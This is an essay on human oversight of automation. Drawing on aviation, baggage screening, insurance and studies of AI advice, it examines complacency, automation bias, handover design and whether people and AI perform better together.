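Automation can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. At each stage, the machine can leave more or less to the person. On the nine-step scale in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), the computer recommends one course of action at step 4 and carries it out with the person's approval at step 5. At step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at step 9 it ignores the person.

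The degree of automation is higher when the machine handles later stages or does more within a stage. Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the system works but cause operators more trouble when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for the effect in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1.

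| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the operator has to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operator's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, although the workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Onnasch and colleagues then looked at the six experiments in which the more automated system chose the action and the less automated one only analysed information. In these, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. They concluded that operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if a bad takeover would have serious consequences. They found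 no medium degree of automation that gave the benefits without worsening performance after a failure.

The −0.90 is striking, but it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, since the others did not measure how well people took over. In addition, the participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. A possible explanation for the result is that people who choose an action themselves have to know the current state of the system, and they need that knowledge when the machine stops.

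Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) got a different result with nuclear plant operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. Crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews dealt with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

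In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pointed out that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant failed, and the computer system that guided crews through test procedures on the pressure relief system was still available to help. More help with a broken valve should hardly make crews worse at dealing with it. The measure of awareness was also unusual. It recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

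These objections are convincing about the experiment, but evidence from professionals is still missing. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning went further, doubting that anyone can deduce performance in a complex system from its level of automation, because such systems behave in ways that can't be predicted from their parts. Even with that dispute unsettled, if two designs perform about equally well in routine conditions, the one that leaves the choice to the operator is probably the safer choice.

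In a cockpit, the flight director goes beyond analysis and recommends a choice, since it tells the pilot where to steer. Insurance software that proposes a price does the same, while a catastrophe model that shows where an insurer's losses would concentrate provides only analysis. Stopping at analysis means giving up the routine benefit in the first row of the table. An insurer that handles thousands of small policies a day may reasonably decide that it needs that benefit.

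### Handing the task back at intervals

A designer can also leave the automation's capabilities unchanged but switch it off occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engines, and they watched for engine faults that the automation missed.

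In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. Control groups left the automation on throughout. All groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes with the automation. In the 40 minutes after the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than they had before it.

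Casner's study of hand-flying left open whether a period of manual work improves the monitoring that follows, but the 1996 experiment suggests that it can. It does not establish whether the benefit would last through a ten-hour flight or still occur after the hundredth handback.

Handing the task back to the operator on a fixed schedule is easy to build because it requires no information about the operator. Basing the handback on performance spares people who are already monitoring well, but the system needs a count of the faults each operator has missed. Researchers can count missed faults in an experiment because they create the faults themselves, but an airline pilot may go months without a fault to detect, leaving no data on how well the pilot is monitoring.

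Some designers want automation to measure the operator's workload and take over or hand back tasks in response. Sheridan reports that aviation used very little of this adaptive automation in 2014, partly because workload was hard to measure quickly and reliably. Pilots normally choose the mode themselves. They can see the weather and traffic and time the switch to suit, but a pilot whose attention has drifted is unlikely to notice that it is time for some manual work.

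Handing tasks back to operators increases their workload. For ten minutes the participants had three manual tasks at once, which is the situation the automation was there to prevent. Each transfer of control also carries its own risks. A sensible schedule would use quiet periods and announce the change in advance. Claims departments could do this at little risk, for example by leaving a random batch of claims unsorted each week, because a reviewer who needs an extra hour would not cause a crash.

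### Planting faults for operators to find

Hardly any airport baggage contains a weapon, so airports show screeners fake threats to give them more to detect. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. At many airports under EU rules, those screeners must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

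The method addresses people's well-documented tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. Laboratory miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% through changes in target frequency alone, according to the literature reviewed in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Radiologists and professional baggage screeners are susceptible too.

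Planted targets could help in two ways. They could make people more willing to report a target, so that they find more real ones but also raise more false alarms. Psychologists call this a shift in criterion. Or planted targets could make people better at telling targets from harmless objects, so that they find more without extra false alarms, which is called a gain in sensitivity. An employer would much prefer a gain in sensitivity, because every false alarm means a bag to open or a patient to recall.

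Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found an apparent gain in sensitivity. Their participants, mostly students, looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 81 people, a fifth of 150 displays contained a target. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays with planted targets, people found 74.4% of the real targets, up from 68.7%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

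Other experiments in the series suggest why. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. People never looked at the target on 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%. But they did not search more items before giving up.

When every planted target was the same letter, people found more of the real targets showing that letter, but no more of those showing the other letter. An operator who practises on planted faults may therefore get better only at finding similar faults. Becker and colleagues think that planting a variety of weapons might prompt screeners to search for weapons in general, but their experiment with letters could not test this.

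Other research is less favourable to planted targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested them against a second reader, the usual safeguard in Australian breast screening. Using one reader per image instead of two freed enough time to add many images that contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with simulated tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people served as first readers in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a small advantage for either method.

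Jeremy Wolfe's team had earlier tried seven remedies for missed targets, including slowing searchers' responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe note that such bursts improved sensitivity as well in two later studies, one of professional baggage screeners and one of specialists who look for cervical cancer. The effect on false alarms seems to depend on the task, so an employer should measure it before adopting the method.

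Telling screeners after every bag whether they were right can also do harm, because they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which this kind of feedback made people more reluctant to report a target. Threat image projection avoids the problem by giving feedback on bags with a planted threat, which reminds screeners that threats exist.

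The fakes also have to look real. In the 2022 study of threat image projection, 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into a bag. The airport's screeners found 88% of planted threats on average, but some of that success may have come from spotting bad fakes, which doesn't improve security. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, but performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is.

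Planting a fault in flight is much harder. A screener who reacts to a fictional gun loses a few seconds, but a crew that reacts to a fictional engine fire may shut down a healthy engine, as crews did after a false warning in the research that Wood reviewed. The software would have to reveal that the fire was fictional before the crew acted, and a crew that had learnt to expect this might wait for the message during a real fire. Designers could limit planted faults to those that require no action, such as a small disagreement between two altimeters that disappears when a pilot reports it. Even then, one display would be temporarily wrong on a passenger flight, and a real fault might occur at the same time.

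Baggage screening suits planted tests because nothing irreversible happens between the screener's answer and the correction. Claims handling is similar, since an insurer could add invented claims with wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue and block the payments automatically. Planting errors in a live catastrophe model would be riskier, because an underwriter might quote a price before anyone removed the error. The letter experiments also strengthen the earlier doubt about underwriting drills.

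### Would less reliable automation be safer?

A less reliable machine might be safer if people watch better when faults are common. The idea is old but still unsettled, and *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, Wang's 2025 article for Transport Canada, lists it among the questions designers should ask. The 1993 monitoring experiment seems to support it, but the benefit there came from varying the reliability, and a designer can vary what operators experience without adding real faults.

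The claim is flawed because an operator can catch a larger share of faults even as more get through. With a less reliable machine, fewer faults get through only if the share the operator misses falls by a larger factor than the fault rate rises.

In Becker's letter experiment, a fifth of the displays contained a target when none were planted, and people missed 31.3% of the targets, or about six per 100 displays. With planted targets, two fifths of all displays contained a target, and people missed 25.6% of the real ones. If the planted targets had also been real and people had missed them at the same rate, they would have missed more targets, about ten per 100 displays, despite catching a larger share. Because the planted targets were fictional, the number of real targets missed fell to about five per 100 real displays.

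The more reliable the automation is, the larger the share of failures an operator must catch for a less reliable version to be safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation fails once in 1,000 cases and its operator catches half the failures. A version that failed once in 100 cases would be safer only if the operator caught more than 95% of them. People rarely monitor that well, and even when they catch a failure, responding to it takes time and sometimes goes wrong.

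Planned handbacks let operators practice taking over at times they choose. Frequent failures provide the same practice, so each failure may do less harm, which is the one respectable argument for less reliable automation. But deliberately installing worse automation seems unlikely to be the best way to provide that practice in any setting.

### Clearer modes and better handovers

An attentive operator can still be wrong about what the machine is doing. An autopilot has many modes, and the same action by the pilot can have a different effect in each. In mode confusion, as Rosenkrans (2008) explains in *Autoflight Audit*, the crew believe the system is in one mode when it is in another, and respond accordingly.

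The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013 shows how this can happen. According to the accident report, which Sheridan quotes, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. The autopilot began to climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controls airspeed. The pilot then lowered the nose to descend.

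None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The aircraft lost height and then speed. The crew tried to abandon the landing at 100 feet, but it was too late, and the landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall in front of the runway.

The report blamed the crew's expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan agrees that more training in the throttle's modes is one answer, but asks whether the system had become too complex for busy people to understand when they needed to. The question is fair, because the pilot had spent years with an autothrottle that controlled the speed, and it stopped doing so because of an action with no obvious connection to speed. A designer could fix this by having the autothrottle resume controlling the speed whenever it falls too low, whatever the mode. This would help even a crew that had misread the mode display,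 whereas a brighter display would help only a crew that looked at it.

Eric Geiselman and three colleagues, who between them had worked as pilots, crew instructors and human-factors researchers, criticised how autopilots hand control back to pilots. They studied the crashes of Air France Flight 447 and of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, both in 2009. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013) reports that they compared a sudden disconnection to a pilot who throws up both hands and tells the co-pilot to take the aircraft. When human pilots hand over control, by contrast, one offers it and the other confirms having taken it.

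Geiselman and colleagues wanted the autopilot to follow the same protocol. US rules required a light and a sound after the autopilot shut off, but they argued that the warning should come before it shut off and that the pilot should then acknowledge taking control. They also proposed displays that use data the aircraft already has to help crews when an instrument or a landing aid is unavailable. They said manufacturers could build these displays affordably with existing technology.

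The proposed protocol works well when a failure builds up gradually. An autopilot that is working harder and harder to hold the aircraft level can alert the crew while there is still time to discuss the problem. The protocol is less suited to a sudden failure like the one on Flight 447, where the autopilot lost the airspeed readings it relied on. To give the crew a few seconds of warning, it would have had to hold the aircraft's attitude and engine power without using those readings. That may be feasible, but someone would have to decide how long the autopilot should continue if nobody acknowledges the warning. Sheridan raises the same difficulty about automation that steps in to give the crew more time. The argument for the protocol is good, but it is based on accident analysis and prototypes, and the protocol still needs a trial.

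The Boeing 737 MAX raised the question of whether a pilot can overrule automation while it is running. Its flight-control software, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when it seemed too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured this angle. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

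Pilots could counter MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to recognise the problem and cut off power to the stabiliser motor. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe MCAS.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree substantially. MCAS now acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots can't hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Boeing also gave crews a working alert that shows when the sensors disagree. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

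Only the alert and the training better equip pilots to respond. The other changes make a false activation less likely or limit its effect, so they would help even a crew that never worked out the cause. This emphasis was right because complacency had little to do with these accidents. Both crews knew that something was pushing the nose down and fought it, so a redesign that made them more watchful would have left the main danger in place.

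### Changing how the advice appears

Much office automation gives advice and leaves the action to a person. Its designers can explain the advice, state how uncertain it is, or make the user think before seeing it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) draws on aviation to recommend that AI assistants explain their advice clearly, state well-calibrated confidence, and show new users examples of wrong output. These suggestions are sensible, but experiments show that explanations can increase over-reliance.

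The best-known experiment on making people think first is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021). It borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where the term refers to routines that interrupt a doctor's snap judgement. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it.

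People in these groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with only an explanation. They also liked the system less, and the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need it least. If a firm lets its staff choose their own settings, most of them will probably switch such a feature off.

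Language models make the problem harder because they can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, so explanations seem to work as a safeguard only if they give the reader something to check.

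Stating uncertainty in words has done somewhat better. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, they agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

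*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three changes to the way a language model presents advice. Its 400 participants attempted logic problems from a law-school entrance test and estimated quantities in images. They answered each question, saw the model's advice, and then answered again. The changes were adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages, and having the model give its reasoning without stating the answer. They reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad. Answering before seeing the advice had evidently not eliminated over-reliance on its own.

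The trade-off matters more as the advice improves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software gives the right recommendation on 90 of 100 claims. A new display leads the reviewer to reject three more of the ten wrong recommendations, but also four more of the 90 right ones. Over-reliance has fallen sharply, but the firm makes one more mistake than before. To reduce mistakes overall, the display would have to raise the rejection rate for wrong advice by more than nine times as much as it raises the rate for right advice. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but an insurer may prefer paying a few doubtful claims to refusing one valid claim from a family whose house has burnt down.

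A disclaimer on every recommendation is a poor remedy by this test, because it doesn't help the user tell good advice from bad. Citing sources is more promising, as are statements of uncertainty that actually vary with the chance of error, because both direct the user's doubt to particular cases. Requiring users to give their own answer first and expressing doubt in general terms fall between these remedies and disclaimers. Planting faults for screeners to find has the same weakness as a disclaimer if it only makes them more willing to raise an alarm.

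These experiments used meals, trivia, medical questions and logic puzzles, and their participants had no career at stake. An underwriter who sees a loss estimate with a wide range may still quote the middle figure because underwriters at other firms are doing so. The range may also be too narrow. A catastrophe model can calculate how much its results vary from one simulated year to the next, but not how wrong its assumptions are. Showing only the first kind of uncertainty could make people trust the model too much.

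### What European regulators ask of cockpit AI

European certification standards for large aircraft already require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to allow the crew to intervene. Machine learning makes both harder to demonstrate, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing further rules for it.

EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). It sets general standards for AI reliability, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA intends to impose these requirements but has not yet done so, and manufacturers can still argue about them.

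In the 2024 issue of its concept paper, which is guidance and not law, EASA asked developers to provide clear, timely explanations that suit the user's task, and to indicate how reliable the output is. The experiments with language models support indicating reliability more than they support providing clear explanations. An explanation can meet all these requirements and still persuade a pilot to accept a wrong answer, so regulators would be wise to ask developers to test whether crews notice when the system is wrong.

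One of the systems on show at EASA's conference in September 2026 does analysis that comes close to making the choice. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, designed it to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and says that the pilot remains the decision-maker. In practice, that will depend on details such as whether the software ranks the options, because a tired crew may treat the top-ranked one as a recommendation.

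EASA is also preparing for systems that leave the operator much less to do. Its June 2026 concept paper extends to advanced automation, which the agency said could lead to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

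## Does it help to change the operator's job?

Retraining and redesign mostly leave operators in the same job, watching a machine and stepping in when it fails. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, thinks researchers have accepted this arrangement too readily. In a talk reported in Volpe's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), she said they took the structure for granted and then "quibbled over the interface, the training, and the procedures".

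An organisation can change the operator's job by having the person do the work while the machine checks it, or by asking for the person's judgement before showing the machine's. It can add a second person or make a named person accountable for the result. It can also put one operator in charge of many machines, so that something needs attention fairly often.

### The person acts and the machine checks

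A pilot who flies while a computer monitors for mistakes keeps practising, and boredom doesn't affect the computer's monitoring. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe a pilot who accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing alone with a hydraulic failure. The pilot noticed the mistake only after a second warning went off, and then switched the autopilot back on.

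This arrangement helps with deskilling, but people can also over-rely on automation that keeps watch for them. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

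| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score, so an employer would be right to install it. But a student who obeyed it every time would have scored 88, and students who had the aid gained less than one point beyond that by also watching for themselves, because they made about as many errors when it was right as they corrected when it was wrong. On average, they missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2.

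The aid in this experiment gave its advice before the students acted, so they could wait for it. A checker that responds only after the person has acted is harder to rely on in this way. For example, an insurer could have underwriters price each risk themselves, then have software flag any price far from its own estimate. The underwriters would keep their skill, although they might still become careless if they expected the software to catch every mistake. The insurer would also lose most of automation's labour savings, which it could afford for a few large factories but not for thousands of household policies.

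### Committing to a judgement first

An operator's job can include giving an answer before seeing the automation's advice, though a screen can also be designed to require this. For example, an underwriter might have to record an estimate of the loss from a bad hurricane before anyone runs the catastrophe model. If the underwriter writes $60 million and the model then gives $25 million (both figures are invented), somebody has to explain the gap. The underwriter may have forgotten that most of the buildings are new, or the model may have the wrong roof type for half of them. An underwriter who saw the model's figure first might never have considered a loss as high as $60 million.

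The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party lists model-independent scenario analysis among its guidelines for more resilient organisations. In a simple version, the underwriter draws a storm's path on a map and adds up the insured property beneath it. If the path covers 3,000 houses insured for $400,000 each, and past storms of similar strength destroyed 15% of the value in their path, the estimated loss is $180 million. The underwriter can't set a price from this estimate, because it gives no probability, but can use it to see that a model's "worst case" of $70 million needs checking.

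However, people may not stick to their first judgement. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes child-welfare caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were tempted to change their own estimates of the risk to a child to match the score their software gave. A firm that wants independent estimates therefore has to keep each person's first estimate and ask for a reason when someone changes it.

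An underwriter's estimate can also lose its independence without anyone changing a figure. An underwriter who has seen the model's results for ten years can predict the next one fairly well, and has a reason to submit that prediction if a large gap means an awkward meeting. The estimate then depends on the model even though it was made first. Building the estimate up from the list of properties, as in the storm exercise, offers some protection because the underwriter has to show the working.

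### Adding a second person

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other, called the pilot monitoring, watches the instruments and the first pilot's actions. In theory, if each pilot misses three faults in ten, independently of the other, both will miss the same fault only nine times in 100.

Skitka tested this with the same flight task. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot watched for events and did two-digit multiplications to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either count.

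If the two students in a pair had watched independently, the number of missed events should have fallen from about 1.85 to about 0.6. The experiment would probably have detected a drop that large, though it could have missed a small benefit. Evidently they did not watch independently. Both relied on the same aid, the co-pilot was busy with sums, and each could assume that the other was looking. Skitka cites earlier research in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

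In 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published a companion study of professional pilots that also found automation bias in two-person crews. None of the pilots flew alone, so the study doesn't show whether having a second pilot reduced the bias.

The student experiment also tested simpler remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error helped somewhat. Students who received the explanation followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. This makes sense, because receiving an instruction can remind a person of the warning, and there is no such reminder when the aid gives no instruction.

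A second person should be a more useful check if the two work from different information. Two underwriters who estimate a loss separately and then compare figures are a better check than two who look at the same model output together. Likewise, two pilots check each other better if one works out the descent from the chart while the other reads it off the computer.

### Can one pilot do the work of two?

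Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with more automation to make up for the absent pilot. Airlines could then carry fewer pilots on long flights. EASA commissioned a study of the idea from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, and that study gives the best recent account of what a second pilot does.

In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator through two emergencies, a passenger's worsening illness and a double hydraulic failure. Both emergencies began while the captain was out of the cockpit, supposedly resting. The pilots left alone followed their checklists carefully. Three rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure at 8 or more, two of them at 10. Rutten and colleagues took this to mean they were near or at their limit. Several pilots thought they would have decided sooner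 where to land with a colleague beside them.

One pilot chose to divert to an airport without realising that it was closed. The pilot discovered the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain, who had just come back. The captain didn't need to know anything about the airport, because explaining the plan was enough for the pilot to notice the mistake. Software that only monitors the controls would not have prompted that explanation.

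Under the plan, a pilot woken in an emergency would also wait fifteen minutes for grogginess to pass before taking part. In the hydraulic emergency, six of the nine returning pilots joined in early. They had not been asleep, so they had less reason to wait, but several said that the rule would be unrealistic in a real emergency too. Many pilots also worried about waking a captain for something that turned out to be trivial. A lone pilot might therefore call for help too late, with nobody there to suggest calling sooner.

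The study was designed to reveal hazards and had too few crews to measure how common they are. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined it with a survey, interviews, reviews of research and a second simulator experiment. They concluded that equal safety with one pilot at the controls "can currently not be demonstrated". The systems they identified for detecting that a pilot has fallen ill were slower and less accurate than a colleague, particularly when the illness was subtle. They found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking between pilots. A pilot who has slept can also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking.

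This finding reflects a lack of proof, since the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of some of the systems they plan to use. A future cockpit might do better. According to AIN's trade-press report *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead with single-pilot operations on large airliners. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, has its members' jobs at stake, but its view of the present evidence matches the researchers'. It also doubts that anyone can ever manage the new risks well enough.

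A second student added nothing in Skitka's experiment, but nobody can show that airliners are safe without a second pilot. The student pairs only had to notice when an aid failed, whereas a second pilot also takes over if the first falls ill, shares the work in an emergency, listens to air traffic control and questions decisions. The burden of proof also differs, because aviation already has a very good record with two pilots, and anyone who wants to remove one has to show that the record will hold. An insurer deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer has no such record, and should ask what the reviewer would do besides look at the same screen.

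### Making someone answerable

Making one person responsible costs less than hiring another. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more.

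Airline pilots already risk their licences and their lives if they fly badly, so an experimenter can't make them much more accountable. Students start with almost nothing at stake, which leaves more room to add accountability. The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful, in which case telling a careless colleague to feel accountable would achieve little.

Over-reliance also depends on what people are held accountable for. An underwriter who will be blamed for departing from the market's view has a good reason to follow the model, so more accountability of that kind would make over-reliance worse. A firm could instead ask underwriters to show how they checked the model's figure, and judge them on that check even when the result is bad.

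In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank supervisors used the term "effective challenge" for criticism by informed people who are objective about a model and can get it changed. They said this requires incentives, competence and influence, which are hard to find together in one person. A junior analyst may see the flaw but lack the standing to delay a trade, while the head of the trading desk has the standing but also a bonus that depends on the trade. Assigning the job to someone with only one or two of the three mainly provides a person to blame if something goes wrong.

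### One operator, many machines

If complacency comes from waiting for failures that hardly ever happen, an employer could reduce it by giving each operator more machines to watch. Suppose a machine needs help once every 200 hours. Someone watching one machine will intervene less than once a month, but someone watching 50 will intervene about every four hours. The second operator stays in practice and has a reason to expect trouble.

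Frequent failures don't guarantee that operators will pay attention, though. The aid in Skitka's first experiment failed twelve times in little more than an hour, and students still missed two fifths of the events it failed to announce. An operator with 50 systems will probably do well when a system signals that it needs help, but badly when one fails without an alert.

Another weakness is that a second system may need help before the operator has finished with the first. If each intervention takes half an hour and problems arise independently, the chance of this is about 12%. That may be tolerable for delivery robots that can stop and wait. But problems often share a cause, such as a storm or a faulty software update, and then dozens of systems may need the operator at once. The operator will also know less about each system than someone who had followed it all morning.

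Claims departments already work roughly like this, with one reviewer handling the doubtful cases among thousands of claims. Most claims can wait until the next day, so a surge causes little more than delay. But a person on the ground responsible for several aircraft would have to take over immediately, with very little idea of what had just happened.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Most of these arrangements assume that a person and a machine together will outperform either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the work in October 2026 with newer studies, all of generative AI, which AI agents found and analysed. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference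 between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The newer studies don't support the hope that this loss is disappearing, although *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on overseeing AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison with the better performer uses only 171 of the update's 1,955 results, however, and the researchers' own checks on the AI agents' work were small.

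In the 2024 analysis, how well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

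The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the machine's. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good basis for overruling software that can. This is Bainbridge's old problem of the supervisor who knows less than the computer, and it will become more common as AI improves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65% and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%.

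These experiments do not establish that the person should be removed, because they measure average performance over a modest number of ordinary cases. A supervisor might lower performance by a few points on a normal day and still prevent one disaster in ten years, which no experiment with a few dozen hotel reviews could detect. But real supervisors may not prevent such disasters, and the evidence on complacency is not encouraging.

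### Splitting the task instead of supervising it

In nearly all the 2024 experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each worked on the whole decision. Only three gave them separate parts, and the average gain in those three was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory because experiments that split a task may differ from the others in many ways.

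A theoretical argument also supports dividing the work. It starts from the observation that supervision fails when a machine is moderately reliable. People keep an eye on a machine that often goes wrong, and complacency about one that almost never goes wrong does little harm. In the middle range, a machine works well enough that people trust it but goes wrong too often to justify that trust.

Even if the supervisor catches none of the machine's errors, the machine is an improvement as long as it makes errors less often than a skilled person doing the task alone. If it makes errors more often, it is an improvement only when the supervisor catches enough of them, which complacent people fail to do. Scholars who make this argument therefore advise against giving high-stakes decisions to a machine unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert.

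Few machines meet that standard for a whole job, but many meet it for part of one. At some borders, an electronic gate checks passports while officers and sniffer dogs deal with smuggling. The officers don't supervise the gate, so they can give their full attention to work that people and dogs do better than machines. This split fails if the gate needs watching. Complacency is worst when other tasks compete for people's attention, so an officer busy with luggage would supervise the gate poorly.

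I would expect pure arithmetic of this kind to persuade a passport office sooner than an insurer.

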